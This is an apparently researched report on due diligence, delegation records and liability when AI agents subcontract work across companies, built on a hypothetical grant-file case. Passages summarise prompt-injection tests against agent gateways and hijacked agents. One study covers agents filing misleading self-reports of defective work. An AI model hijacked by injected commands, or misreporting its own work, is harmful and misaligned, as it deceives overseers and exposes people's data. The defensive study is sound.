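The grant agency is outside the directive because the directive defines a company by its legal form. The cloud platform is probably large enough to be covered, and so are some of the biggest consultancies, although a network of separate national partnerships might not count as one group. The vendor and the translation firm almost certainly fall below the thresholds, but they may still be affected. In its briefing *EU CSDDD Finalized*, the sustainability advisory organisation BSR expects covered companies to pass requirements on to others. The directive is an alternative to flow-down clauses but still uses them. It directs companies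 to seek contractual assurances from direct partners, who should obtain matching ones from their own suppliers.

#### Beyond direct suppliers

The European Commission had proposed limiting the duty mainly to direct business partners. The law firm Noerr's *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* explains that the final text did not adopt this limit. A company no longer has to map its whole chain. Instead, it carries out a scoping exercise, using only reasonably available information, and then looks closely at the areas where harm is most likely and most severe.

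Suppose a large consultancy decides that translation is such an area. It can ask the vendor which firm does the work, and the vendor cannot treat the name as a trade secret if the consultancy has a justified need for it. The consultancy may then seek a promise directly from the translation firm. If it wants an independent check of a small firm, it must pay for the check, whereas small defence suppliers had no such protection from the cost of CMMC.

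A company may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only when it can't reasonably get the information elsewhere. This protects small firms from too many questionnaires. Few firms publish their storage settings in any detail, so the consultancy could probably justify asking about them, but it would first have to suspect that translation was a problem.

Anyone with reasonable grounds to think they are affected can complain to a covered company. If the complaint is well founded, the company must treat the harm as identified and act on it. An applicant could therefore demand an answer from the consultancy about a firm three contracts away from the agency.

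The applicant may also be able to get damages, depending on the country. Where national law makes the company liable, the applicant has a right to full compensation, and the company may be liable even if it collected contractual promises or used an outside auditor.

#### Do bought AI services count?

The directive's definition of the chain of activities does not mention AI. The chain includes upstream partners' activities "related to the production of goods or the provision of services by that company". Most of the examples are physical, such as extracting raw materials and transporting parts, but they also include developing "the product or the service". The document-analysis agent reads the files that the consultancy is paid to assess, so its work seems clearly related to the service. On this reading, the vendor is a direct business partner and the translation firm is an indirect one.

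A chatbot that helps consultancy staff book meeting rooms is much less likely to count. No court has yet decided where the boundary lies. The Commission must issue its first guidelines by July 2027, and these may help.

The chain is much shorter downstream, where it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product on the company's behalf, so a model developer does not have to investigate how the vendor uses its model. Before the directive was adopted, campaigners warned in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology* that many of technology's most severe human rights risks arise downstream. BSR, however, treats the way a company designs its AI systems as part of its own operations, so a developer would still have to consider whether its model tends to leak private data, but not whether a consultancy uses it to read grant letters. *The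 EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, from the British legal research institute BIICL, adds that large AI providers may face overlapping and possibly conflicting duties under the two laws.

The harm must also be one that the directive covers. Its annex includes unlawful interference with a person's privacy and correspondence, and secretly storing letters might qualify. The annex does not mention a right to have a person review a refusal, or a single email from the wrong sender. Only one of the agency's three requirements therefore has a clear place in the directive.

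The agency can make more use of due diligence through its own contract. The directive lets public buyers consider due diligence, including voluntary due diligence, when they award contracts, and make it a condition of performance. The agency could require a consultancy with 40 employees to follow the OECD's steps for the grant files. Following the voluntary guidance would then be a contractual duty, although the consultancy would still only have to make an effort, not guarantee a result.

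### What older regimes changed

Due diligence laws have existed long enough to show some results. A 2010 American law requires listed companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to try to find out whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where mines have financed armed groups. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews samples of the companies' reports, estimated that about 30% of the companies could determine this in 2014, the first year of reporting, 49% in 2015 and 56% in 2018.

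Companies did learn more about their supply chains, but after five years many still could not say which country their minerals came from. Even those that knew the country did not necessarily know whether a particular mine had paid an armed group.

The effects on violence are much less encouraging. In a 2024 report, GAO found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Congo and linked it to a spread of violence around small gold mines. Some buyers avoided the region altogether because of the law. Parker, Foltz and Elsea's *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016) estimates that infant deaths more than doubled in villages near the affected mines, probably because families lost income and could afford less health care. The Congolese government had also suspended mining for some months, so the law did not cause all of this harm. Still, the harm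 is a good reason for the EU to have dropped the duty to end relationships with suppliers.

#### France and Germany

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm in their supply chains. The first judgment on the substance of a plan came more than six years later, in December 2023, after a union sued the postal company La Poste over undocumented workers at its subcontractors. The Paris court found that La Poste had described its risks too generally and ordered it to improve its risk map and its checks on subcontractors, but declined to prescribe specific protective measures. An appeal court upheld the ruling in June 2025.

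Germany's law, which has applied since 2023, requires companies to examine direct suppliers regularly but indirect ones generally only when there are concrete signs of a violation. Under such a rule, the consultancy could wait to examine the translation firm until something had already gone wrong. The responsible federal office reported just under 500 checks in the first year and no fines. Those numbers could mean that companies behaved well or that the office was lenient, and they don't show whether the law helped the people it was supposed to protect. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the companies' annual reports.

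#### Social audits

Many companies check suppliers through social audits, in which inspectors visit a factory and look at wages, hours and safety. In August 2012 Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, obtained a well-known certificate for good working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. One disaster can't show how well audits work in general, but broader evidence on audits is also discouraging. The political scientist Richard Locke and his colleagues studied Nike's audit records in the 2000s and found that conditions at almost 80% of its suppliers had stayed the same or become worse.

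The result of an audit depends partly on who carries it out. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when they had less training, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit. An AI vendor that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same incentive to report fewer violations.

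An experiment that the economist Laura Boudreau published in 2024 found better results. It covered 84 garment factories in Bangladesh that supplied a group of multinational buyers. The buyers enforced a local law on worker safety committees sooner in a randomly chosen half of the factories than in the rest. Compliance improved, and safety improved slightly. These buyers acted together, demanded something specific and bought enough clothing for the factories to care. Whether an AI customer could do the same depends on what it can find out and how much its suppliers need its business.

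### Can anyone map an AI chain?

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public attempt so far to map AI supply chains. The researchers began with 36 major model providers and searched Google month by month for reports of partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract every relationship described in the pages. By October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents and a network of about 9,700 actors, or 4,520 after they dropped names that rarely appeared.

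The extraction seems accurate. In a random sample of 50 relationships, 45 were correct on every point the researchers checked. The sources for another four were unavailable or could not be checked for other reasons, and one entry listed an established deal as proposed. The map can also reveal relationships a customer might not guess. For example, one entry lists ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

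The larger problem is that public documents omit private deals, as Cen and colleagues point out. They searched in English, could not get past many paywalls, and found the most about companies close to the big model providers. Press releases may also exaggerate a partnership. The grant agency could probably learn from such a map which cloud platforms offer the general model, but it would be very unlikely to find a small translation firm that the vendor pays by credit card.

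This is a problem for the EU's scoping exercise, which relies on reasonably available information. A consultancy that started from public sources would know most about the companies that are already closely watched. The translation firm, which holds the letters and made the mistake, would stay beyond the consultancy's accountability horizon.

Even a complete map of companies would not show which translation firm received a particular letter. Minerals are easier to trace in one respect, because somebody can seal and label a bag of ore at the mine. Nobody can tell from the word "refused" which AI model wrote it. As Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, different models can produce the same output, so an output alone may not reveal its source.

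The agency's own chain is much smaller than the whole industry, though. Tracing it requires about five names, and each firm knows the next one. The conflict-minerals companies had to trace metal through traders and smelters they had never dealt with, and over half eventually established its origin. A consultancy that asks its vendor directly and makes the answer a condition of buying should do better, as long as the vendor uses a fixed set of suppliers.

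### Leverage over a model provider

If the general model costs the vendor 20 cents per file, the 10,000 grant files would bring the model provider $2,000. No provider will change its retention policy for that amount, and the consultancy isn't its customer.

Hopkins and colleagues describe a market in which a few well-funded organisations produce the most advanced models, but note that large business customers can have considerable influence. The OECD acknowledges that small companies struggle to exert leverage and encourages them to work together, within the limits of competition law.

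The consultancy has more influence over the firms nearest to it in the chain. It may be one of the vendor's 50 clients, and the vendor may provide a tenth of the translation firm's income. In a clothing chain, a famous brand is often much bigger than the factories that supply it. In the grant chain, the small firms are in the middle and the largest companies are further down, so pressure from the top works on the vendor and the translation firm but has little effect on the model provider.

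#### Leaving a supplier

A company's leverage over a supplier usually depends on the threat to leave. According to the OECD, some developers of general-purpose AI are "difficult or impossible to disengage from" because there are so few of them. In such cases, it advises companies to keep monitoring the supplier, review the decision to stay when circumstances change and perhaps explain publicly why the relationship continues. These steps put little pressure on the supplier.

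Moving to another model also costs money, and Hopkins and colleagues note that it may be expensive for an application built around one model's peculiarities. The vendor might redirect its requests to a different model in an afternoon, but it would then have to retest whether the agent reads budgets correctly and obeys the ban on contact. Even the Department of War allowed 180 days for removing Claude from its systems.

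A vendor's threat to leave is most useful when providers differ on the point that matters to the vendor. If one provider keeps prompts for 30 days and another deletes them immediately, a vendor that needs immediate deletion has a good reason to switch. The translation firm is even easier to replace, because many firms can translate a Polish letter.

### Suppliers that change during the work

A garment buyer who inspects a factory can usually expect it to be in the same place six months later. The EU directive requires companies to reassess their supply chains at least every five years, and sooner after a significant change or when new risks may have arisen. Five years is far too long for an AI chain, because a provider may retire a model with two months' notice.

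A supplier's new model probably counts as a significant change if it affects the risk, but the consultancy has to know about it. The supplier's name, address and certificates may stay the same while its model starts to translate legal phrases differently. Due diligence traditionally examines companies, so a consultancy that only checks whether its supplier is still the same firm will miss this change.

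When an agent selects firms at runtime, the consultancy or vendor can do the due diligence before a firm joins the agent's approved list. This also limits the work involved. Examining eight translation firms for two days each takes 16 working days, while examining every firm in an open directory might never end.

### Checking a few providers for everyone

Concentration may also make due diligence easier, because so many AI products depend on the same few models. If 1,000 customers each examined the same four model providers, they would carry out 4,000 examinations, and each provider would answer the same questions 1,000 times. A shared scheme would need only four and could afford much better experts.

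The OECD uses the term "control points" for places in a supply chain where a few companies deal with very many others. It gives foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, as an example. It recommends that customers check whether a control point carries out its own due diligence, which saves them from examining every firm behind it in detail. In minerals, the smelters are control points, since ore from many mines passes through relatively few of them. FedRAMP plays a similar role for the security of cloud services.

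A shared examination would suit questions that have the same answer for every customer, such as whether the provider trains on business customers' text, how long it keeps prompts, and who can read them. A group of buyers would also have more leverage than any one buyer alone, judging by the safety committees in Bangladesh. The provider might welcome the scheme, since it would spend less time on questionnaires.

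The scheme would need to avoid the weaknesses of social audits. Buyers or a public body should pay the auditors, the auditors should rotate periodically, and each new model should require a new check. Because 1,000 customers would rely on the same report, a mistake in it would also affect all of them at once.

Even a good report on the general model would not show the agency how the vendor uses it. The provider can't know whether the agent has an email account or whether a consultant reads the letters before approving a refusal. The scheme also would not cover the translation firm, which is too small to be a control point. Only the vendor deals with this firm directly, and it can offer the firm enough business to influence it. The consultancy should therefore spend its limited effort on the vendor, and use the agent only if the translation firm has been properly examined.

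## Recording who delegated what to which agent

Even a careful examination of the translation firm can't show which pages it later received or who allowed this. If an applicant complains six months after a refusal, somebody has to reconstruct this from records the software made at the time. The most developed records of this kind come from access control, where a program must show a signed permission before opening a file.

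### A chain of signed permissions

OAuth is a standard for access tokens, the kind of digital key that attackers stole in the Drift breach. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines how a program can exchange one token for another, so that each agent in a chain can hold its own.

Suppose the translation agent collects each page from the vendor's file store itself. The chain would work like this:

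1. A consultant signs in and authorises the document-analysis agent to read the grant files and write scores. An authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, gives the agent a signed token with these permissions.
2. The document-analysis agent reaches a page in Polish. The server receives its token with a request for a new one that the translation agent can use. The request may include proof of the translation agent's identity.
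3. The server checks the request and issues a token for that one page, valid for perhaps a minute.
4. The translation agent shows the new token to the file store, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the permission, hands over the page and logs the request.

The new token can name everyone involved, in a field called "act" (for "actor"):

```
{
  "sub": "consultant",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translation-agent",
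    "act": { "sub": "document-analysis-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first line names the person the agents are acting for. The outer "act" names the agent now using the token, and the inner one names the previous agent in the chain. A longer chain would have more nested "act" entries.

An investigator could read the whole chain from this one entry, but the file store is allowed to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. As Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, earlier actors are "informational only". Even if the vendor had discovered that morning that somebody had hijacked the document-analysis agent, the file store could not treat that agent's name in the inner field as a reason to refuse the page.

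The standard also leaves many decisions to the server. The server can issue a token that identifies only the consultant, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation, and the log would then look as if the consultant had opened the page. The standard allows the new token to have narrower permissions than the old one but doesn't require it. Cancelling the first token doesn't automatically cancel the second. A customer that wants a usable record should therefore ask for tokens that name the agents, expire quickly and carry narrower permissions at every step.

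### How permissions shrink

A formula for the shrinking comes from Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*. An agent's scope, S, lists the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may see, and the combinations of actions it may not perform in one session. For the agent at position i in the chain,

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ).

An agent may do only what both the party above it and its own role allow. For resources, actions and data, the symbol ⊓ keeps whatever appears in both lists. For forbidden combinations, it keeps whatever appears in either list, so an agent can't drop a restriction it inherits. A gateway outside the AI model calculates this, because an agent under an attacker's influence might grant itself more permissions.

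| Party | What its role allows | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | Read all 10,000 files, write scores, send email | The same, as the starting point |
| Document-analysis agent | Read all files, write scores, search the web | Read all files, write scores |
| Translation agent | Read page 3 of file 4,112, send email | Read page 3 of file 4,112 |

The translation agent can't send email through the gateway, even though its role includes email, because the document-analysis agent had no email permission to pass on.

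Each session also has limits that no agent can raise for the agents below it. With a depth limit of two, the translation agent could work on the page but couldn't delegate to a third agent. Spending by one agent reduces what the agents below it can spend. If the session has $500 for computing and the document-analysis agent has used $480, the translation agent can spend at most $20.

Another ceiling limits the "blast radius", a score from 0 to 1 for the damage that access to something could do. By default, this ceiling falls by 30% at each step. If the consultant's ceiling were 1, the document-analysis agent's would be 0.7 and the translation agent's 0.49. Muruaga gives external email an illustrative score of 0.78, so neither agent could send it.

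#### What the tests found

Muruaga ran 99 tests on chains of two to eight steps, and the software gave the intended answer every time. Since the same person wrote the rules and the tests, this mostly shows that the program follows its own rules. The tests using attacks from public benchmarks are more informative. In 609 pairings of an ordinary task with an attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Attempts to steal data or money succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the setting, and never succeeded with it. The success rate of attempts to manipulate something, such as a calendar or a scheduled payment, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

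The checks took less than a millisecond on an idle laptop, but they blocked some legitimate work. The share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest setting, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions. The protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In another benchmark, leaving one pair off the list let 39.9% of data thefts through, compared with none under the full list.

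#### A live map instead of tokens

A token records what somebody permitted at one moment, while the design in *Overlaying Governance* uses a continuously updated record of who has delegated to whom. When the translation agent requests a page, the software checks whether an unbroken chain of delegations leads back to a person who is allowed to read the file, and whether the agent is working in a session that covers it. If the consultant withdraws the first delegation, every agent that depended on it loses access at its next request. The paper includes a proof that, within the model, no agent gets access without such a chain and session.

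The tests measured speed and memory use, and memory use rose by at most 20%. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds on invented data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relationships. In the largest cases, the average check took about twice as long as it did without agents. The chains extended at most two steps beyond the first agent, so the results are limited evidence of how longer chains would perform.

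Both designs also assume that one trusted system checks every request. The vendor could run such a system for its own agents, but it would not cover the translation firm's servers.

### What standards bodies have adopted

An agent needs two exchanges to cross from one company to another. The vendor's authorisation server issues a short-lived signed statement addressed to the translation firm's server, which checks it and issues its own token. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes this procedure, which companies repeat at every boundary.

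It is the most advanced of the recent proposals. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets many of the internet's technical standards, and its steering group approved the proposal in the summer of 2026, according to *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026). The proposal is due to become a Proposed Standard, the status that token exchange has had since January 2020. According to the IETF record, it has many implementations, including one in the login software Keycloak.

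Proposals for recording the whole chain are at a much earlier stage. DeCock, an engineer at the identity-software company Duende, cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth working group alone. Anyone can submit such a draft, and most never become standards.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps in the "act" field that matter for the grant files. The field shows who was in the chain but not what limits applied at each step, and the server writes it without a signed confirmation from the agent that delegated the task. If the document-analysis agent's owner denied having sent a page to the translation agent, the field would provide only the server's record. The draft is meant to fill both gaps, but it expires on 8 December 2026 unless somebody renews it. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes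 optional receipts that record where a delegation came from.

Companies may not want to reveal the whole chain. Prasad and colleagues define six formats. Some disclose every actor, while others disclose only a few or only the current one. Another draft that DeCock describes removes a company's internal details before the record goes to a partner. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets and applicants' data, but it could remove the job number an investigator would need later.

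A token that names "translation-agent" also doesn't show who is responsible for the agent or which model it runs. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose an identity that ties each agent to a responsible person through a signed, time-limited delegation and includes a fingerprint of the agent's model. Their design needs no trusted intermediary, so it suits a chain of separate companies better than a single gateway does. The translation firm could compute the fingerprint from its downloaded model, but the vendor couldn't compute one for the general model because it never receives the parameters.

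### Permissions shrink, but duties must persist

All these schemes pass on permissions, but the agency's requirements are mostly duties. A duty must bind the last company as strictly as the first, even though permissions should shrink at each step. If the ban on keeping files weakened at each step, it would be weakest at the translation firm, which has the letters.

A permission can also end just when the duty starts to matter. The translation agent's token might expire after a minute, but by then the firm has the page and should delete it. The file store can refuse further requests, but it can't erase anything from the firm's servers. If the document-analysis agent pastes the page into a message, as in the original example, the translation agent doesn't need a token to read it.

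| Requirement | What a permission can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody keeps the files or trains on them | Limit which pages an agent can open | Make a firm delete a page it already has |
| No system contacts applicants | Withhold the email tool | Stop a firm from using its own email |
| A person reviews every refusal | Block a refusal until somebody approves it | Make that person read the letter |

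Muruaga's gateway can require a single-use approval for one exact action, so nobody can reuse the approval of one refusal for another. In an early draft that DeCock describes, the system that would carry out the action issues a signed description of it and waits for approval. The agency's grant database could be set to record a refusal only with such an approval. This is much better than letting an agent ask "Shall I go ahead?" in a chat window, because the database can't verify the answer.

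Forbidden combinations are the part of Muruaga's formula most like a duty, because they accumulate down the chain. A ban on reading a file and then sending something outside would still apply to every agent below. However, the gateway tracks combinations only within one session, and when a test split the reading and the sending between two sessions, it allowed both. A hand-off to another company's system would often start a new session, so the ban could stop applying there.

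Narrow permissions can make a duty harder to perform. An agent allowed to open only page 3 can't check whether "refused" makes sense given the other pages. The vendor might therefore let the translation agent read the whole application, although this would show the translation firm more personal data.

#### Signing a new obligation at each step

In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) present a design that does pass on duties. They separate whether an agent was allowed to act from whether it did what it was supposed to do. In one example, a shopping agent may spend up to $60 at approved shops on a laptop charger. It buys a 65-watt charger for $45 and passes every permission check, but the user needed a 100-watt one.

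Under the protocol, every delegation creates a new obligation, which the delegating and receiving agents both sign. For example, the document-analysis agent and the translation agent might sign an obligation requiring the translation agent to translate the page, return the original with the translation, and store nothing. Afterwards, a set of checkers compares the evidence with the obligation and decides whether the receiving agent met it. The checkers judge each link in the chain separately, and an agent's record also reflects its choice of sub-agents.

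Somebody still has to write the agency's ban into each new obligation, which is much the same problem as copying a flow-down clause. The agents' signatures bind the companies behind them only if those companies have agreed to be bound, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that the legal weight of the records varies between countries.

The most useful part for the grant agency is a ranking of evidence, from an agent's unsupported statement at the bottom to a mathematical proof at the top. A signed statement ranks only one step above an unsigned one, because the signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true. If the translation firm sends a signed message that it has deleted a page, the agency still has only the firm's word. A report from tamper-resistant hardware would be stronger evidence, although it might not cover a copy on another machine.

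The tests of RAILS did not cover subdelegation, so for chains it remains an untested design. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave how to assign fault along a chain to future work.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems and tested whether language models could identify the agent at fault. The models also had to name the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

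Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date. But even a better model can't find a fault that the records don't show. In 2026, for example, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan gave nine models from four companies invented reports of finished programming jobs, some of which had a hidden defect. In 30 of the 180 cases, an honest report and a misleading one had the same wording. When given only the agent's own report, no model accepted the honest work more often than the defective work.

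The models differed mainly in how lenient they were. Four accepted none of the defective jobs that had only a self-report, but they also accepted at most half of the legitimate work. Mistral Large accepted 86.7% of those defective jobs. If a consultancy used a model to judge the translation firm's assurances, the verdict might therefore depend more on the model than on the firm.

All nine models rejected every defective job when the evidence included a trustworthy log that named the failing tests. The task was easy, and the models had to decide only whether a job had failed, not which agent in a chain was to blame. Still, the result suggests that the agency would gain more from better logs than from a cleverer investigator.

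#### Running the work again

The vendor could also use the definition of a decisive step to test the mistranslation, by replacing "refused" with the correct "still to be confirmed" and running the document-analysis agent again. If the agent now scores the application as eligible, the mistranslation was probably decisive.

The vendor should repeat the test with each translation, because a model may give different answers to the same input. If the model finds the application eligible in 19 of 20 runs with the correct translation and in 1 of 20 with the wrong one, the translation clearly matters. If the figures are 11 and 9, the translation explains little, and the vendor has to look for another cause or a combination of causes.

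The experiment requires the same version of the general model, which its provider may have retired by then. It also requires the original page, the translation and the instructions the agent received. The vendor has all three here, so it doesn't need the translation firm's help to show that the translation changed the outcome, but it does need that help to find out why the translation was wrong.

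### When several companies hold the logs

Muruaga assumes a single trusted store for the whole record. In the grant chain, five organisations hold different parts of it.

| Organisation | What its records can show |
|---|---|
| Agency | The final decision and the original application |
| Consultancy | Who approved the refusal, and when |
| Agent vendor | The page it sent, the translation it received and the agent's instructions |
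| Cloud platform | Which version of the general model answered |
| Translation firm | Which translation model ran, with what settings, and whether the server stored the page |

The records may be hard to connect. The vendor might call the task "job 77" while the translation firm lists it under its own request number. With 10,000 files and several requests per second, matching records by time alone would be unreliable. A random reference number attached to every task would solve this without revealing the applicant's name, but each company has to keep it and pass it on.

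The firm that made the mistake may also control the evidence of it. In Muruaga's log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the sequence. But removing the newest entries leaves no gap, so a firm that discovered a mistake this afternoon could delete every entry since lunchtime. To guard against this, the translation firm could send its latest fingerprint to the agency every hour.

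Muruaga's gateway also blocks any action it can't record. That makes the log complete for actions that pass through the gateway, but not for whatever the translation firm does with a page on its own servers. A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a log since a certain time, but not that the firm recorded everything.

Firms also keep logs for different periods. If the translation firm deletes its logs after 30 days and an applicant appeals after 90, the vendor can still show that the translation was wrong, but may not be able to show which model produced it. The contracts should set the same minimum retention period for every firm, long enough to cover appeals.

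#### Keeping evidence without keeping the files

A longer period seems to conflict with the agency's ban on keeping the files, since the best evidence of a mistranslation is the page itself. The translation firm can avoid most of this conflict by keeping only fingerprints of the page and its translation, together with the reference number and the model version. Nobody could practically reconstruct a full page from its fingerprint. But if the vendor later produces the translation, an investigator can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one the firm kept. A match would show that the word "refused" came from the translation firm, not the vendor.

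The vendor can return the text of each translation to the agency with its reference number, and the firms below the agency can then delete their copies. The agency already has the applicants' letters, so storing the translations beside them adds little risk. If an applicant appeals, the agency can have someone who reads Polish compare the translation with the letter, even if the translation firm has gone out of business.

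## Holding one contractor answerable for the whole chain

Matching fingerprints can prove that the translation firm wrote the word "refused", but the agency has no contract with that firm and generally can't make it pay. The agency could instead have the consultancy accept liability for the work of every company and program below it, as if the work were its own. If an applicant's letter then turned up in a training set, the agency could claim compensation from the consultancy without showing who had put it there.

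Under an ordinary contract, a contractor that promises a result is already in breach if it doesn't deliver, whichever subcontractor was at fault. But many consulting contracts require only reasonable care, and a consultancy that had vetted its vendor properly could argue that it met that standard. The stronger clause removes this argument, much as GSA's March draft would have.

The case for such a clause has four premises. The consultancy chose the chain and profits from it, so it should bear the consequences. It can estimate the risk, include it in its price and insure against it. The agency can't see the chain, so it can't establish whether the consultancy was at fault. And the consultancy can recover what it pays from the supplier that caused the loss. These premises are roughly true of a builder who hires a plumber, but less true of a consultancy whose vendor sells an agent that can pick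 its own helpers.

### The law of sub-agents

American courts dealt with a similar problem long before software. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), whose rules courts commonly consult, covers subagents in section 3.15. A subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do part of what the agent agreed to do, and "for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible to the principal". If a homeowner's estate agent appoints a local broker and the broker loses the buyer's deposit, the estate agent is responsible to the homeowner.

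A subagent is also the principal's agent, so the broker owes the homeowner loyalty and must follow the homeowner's lawful instructions. A chain of contracts doesn't provide these duties. If the same rule covered the grant chain, the translation firm would have a direct duty to the agency.

An agent needs authority to appoint a subagent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that agents generally may not delegate unless they reasonably believe, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. They may also delegate in an emergency or similar surprise if they can't reach the principal and have to protect the principal's interests. A letter in Georgian that no approved firm can read is a surprise, but this second exception doesn't cover it, because the application can wait until someone at the agency can be reached.

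#### Why the rule doesn't cover software

Under the Restatement, principals and agents must be persons, meaning people or organisations that can hold rights and owe duties. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, cites the official comment, which excludes computer programs from both roles and treats them as instruments of whoever uses them. An agency relationship also requires the agent's consent, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software never agrees to anyone's control.

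Powell notes that the comment describes programs "at present" and argues that the law should recognise autonomous systems as persons. This would do little for the grant agency, because a program with legal personality but no money can't pay for a mistake. Cheong, Hua and colleagues add in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent has no reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it. Kolt notes that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often cause it because they aren't good enough at the task. A fine won't make a translation model better at Polish, but it might persuade the firm that runs the model to test it.

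The rule could still apply to the companies behind the AI agents, but a company that sells a service isn't necessarily anyone's agent. According to the Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, it can be unclear whether someone is a subagent or just a provider of services. The vendor sells the same product to 50 clients and lets none of them direct how it works, so a court would probably regard it as a supplier.

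Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, suggest a way around this difficulty. They would treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and do both in ways that suit software, such as limits in the interfaces through which an agent requests services. The agency can likewise write the appointing agent's responsibility under section 3.15 into its contract with the consultancy, so that nobody has to decide whether the vendor is a subagent.

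### Did the consultancy choose the chain?

The consultancy chose the vendor but not the translation firm. If the document-analysis agent found that firm in a directory, no person chose it. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan, a graduate law student at Berkeley, asks how existing liability rules would work in such cases. The rules matter most to outsiders such as applicants, who have no contract to rely on.

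Under the component-parts doctrine, a carmaker that buys its brakes from a supplier is liable for the finished car. The brake maker is generally liable only if the brakes were defective or it was substantially involved in fitting them into the car's design. The doctrine assumes that someone chose the parts before the car left the factory. When one agent recruits another at runtime, a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer is the "assembler" of a product whose parts it never specified. The vendor is a plausible assembler, since it chose to sell an agent that recruits others. But product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so an applicant who lost a grant would probably need a different claim.

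Employer liability, or *respondeat superior*, makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Anita Srinivasan argues that the doctrine requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authorisation breaks when agents hand work across company boundaries. This seems too strict, because the Restatement's test is only whether an employee was doing assigned work or acting under the employer's control, so an employer can be liable for a crash it never authorised.

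A bigger obstacle is that the doctrine covers employees, and neither a program nor an independent supplier is one. Cheong and colleagues also find the tests for scope of employment a poor fit, because they depend on human failings and motives. Getting drunk during working hours, for example, may fall within the scope of employment for a sailor but not for a truck driver, and a translation agent does nothing comparable. Cheong and colleagues do endorse the doctrine's rationale, that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk.

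Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As Anita Srinivasan notes, the law doesn't settle which company should pay when the systems of three companies interact. One of her proposals is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. In the grant chain, that developer would be the vendor, which also controls the list of translation firms its agent may use.

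In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) say that a principal who carelessly picks an unsuitable AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts picking others, Gabison and Xian expect claims to focus on negligent supervision instead. They also expect that each party may be liable for the whole harm if courts can't separate its causes. An applicant could then claim the full loss from whichever company had the money, and that company would have to pursue the others.

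Judges have so far focused on the company behind the software when deciding who can be held responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites a California court that allowed a claim against Workday, a seller of AI screening software, to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an employer's agent. Workday is a company, so a lack of legal personality did not stand in the way of the claim.

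The consultancy has little reason to complain that its vendor's agent made the decision, because the consultancy chose a tool that makes such decisions. Its complaint would be much stronger if the agency had required a particular AI product. A fair clause would exclude failures of tools that the customer selected or supplied, unless the contractor used them carelessly.

### Is the consultancy the right firm to hold responsible?

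The agency may know which firms handle personal data, but it usually can't see what they do. This is a good reason to give it one company to claim from. Making the consultancy answerable doesn't mean it can prevent the failure, though, because it may not be able to see past the vendor.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents that act on people's online accounts, proposes assigning responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The agent's provider would answer for actions beyond the agent's permissions and for missing logs, while the account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a warning. Applied to the grant files, this principle would make the translation firm responsible for storage, the vendor for the choice of translation firms, and the consultancy for the review of refusals.

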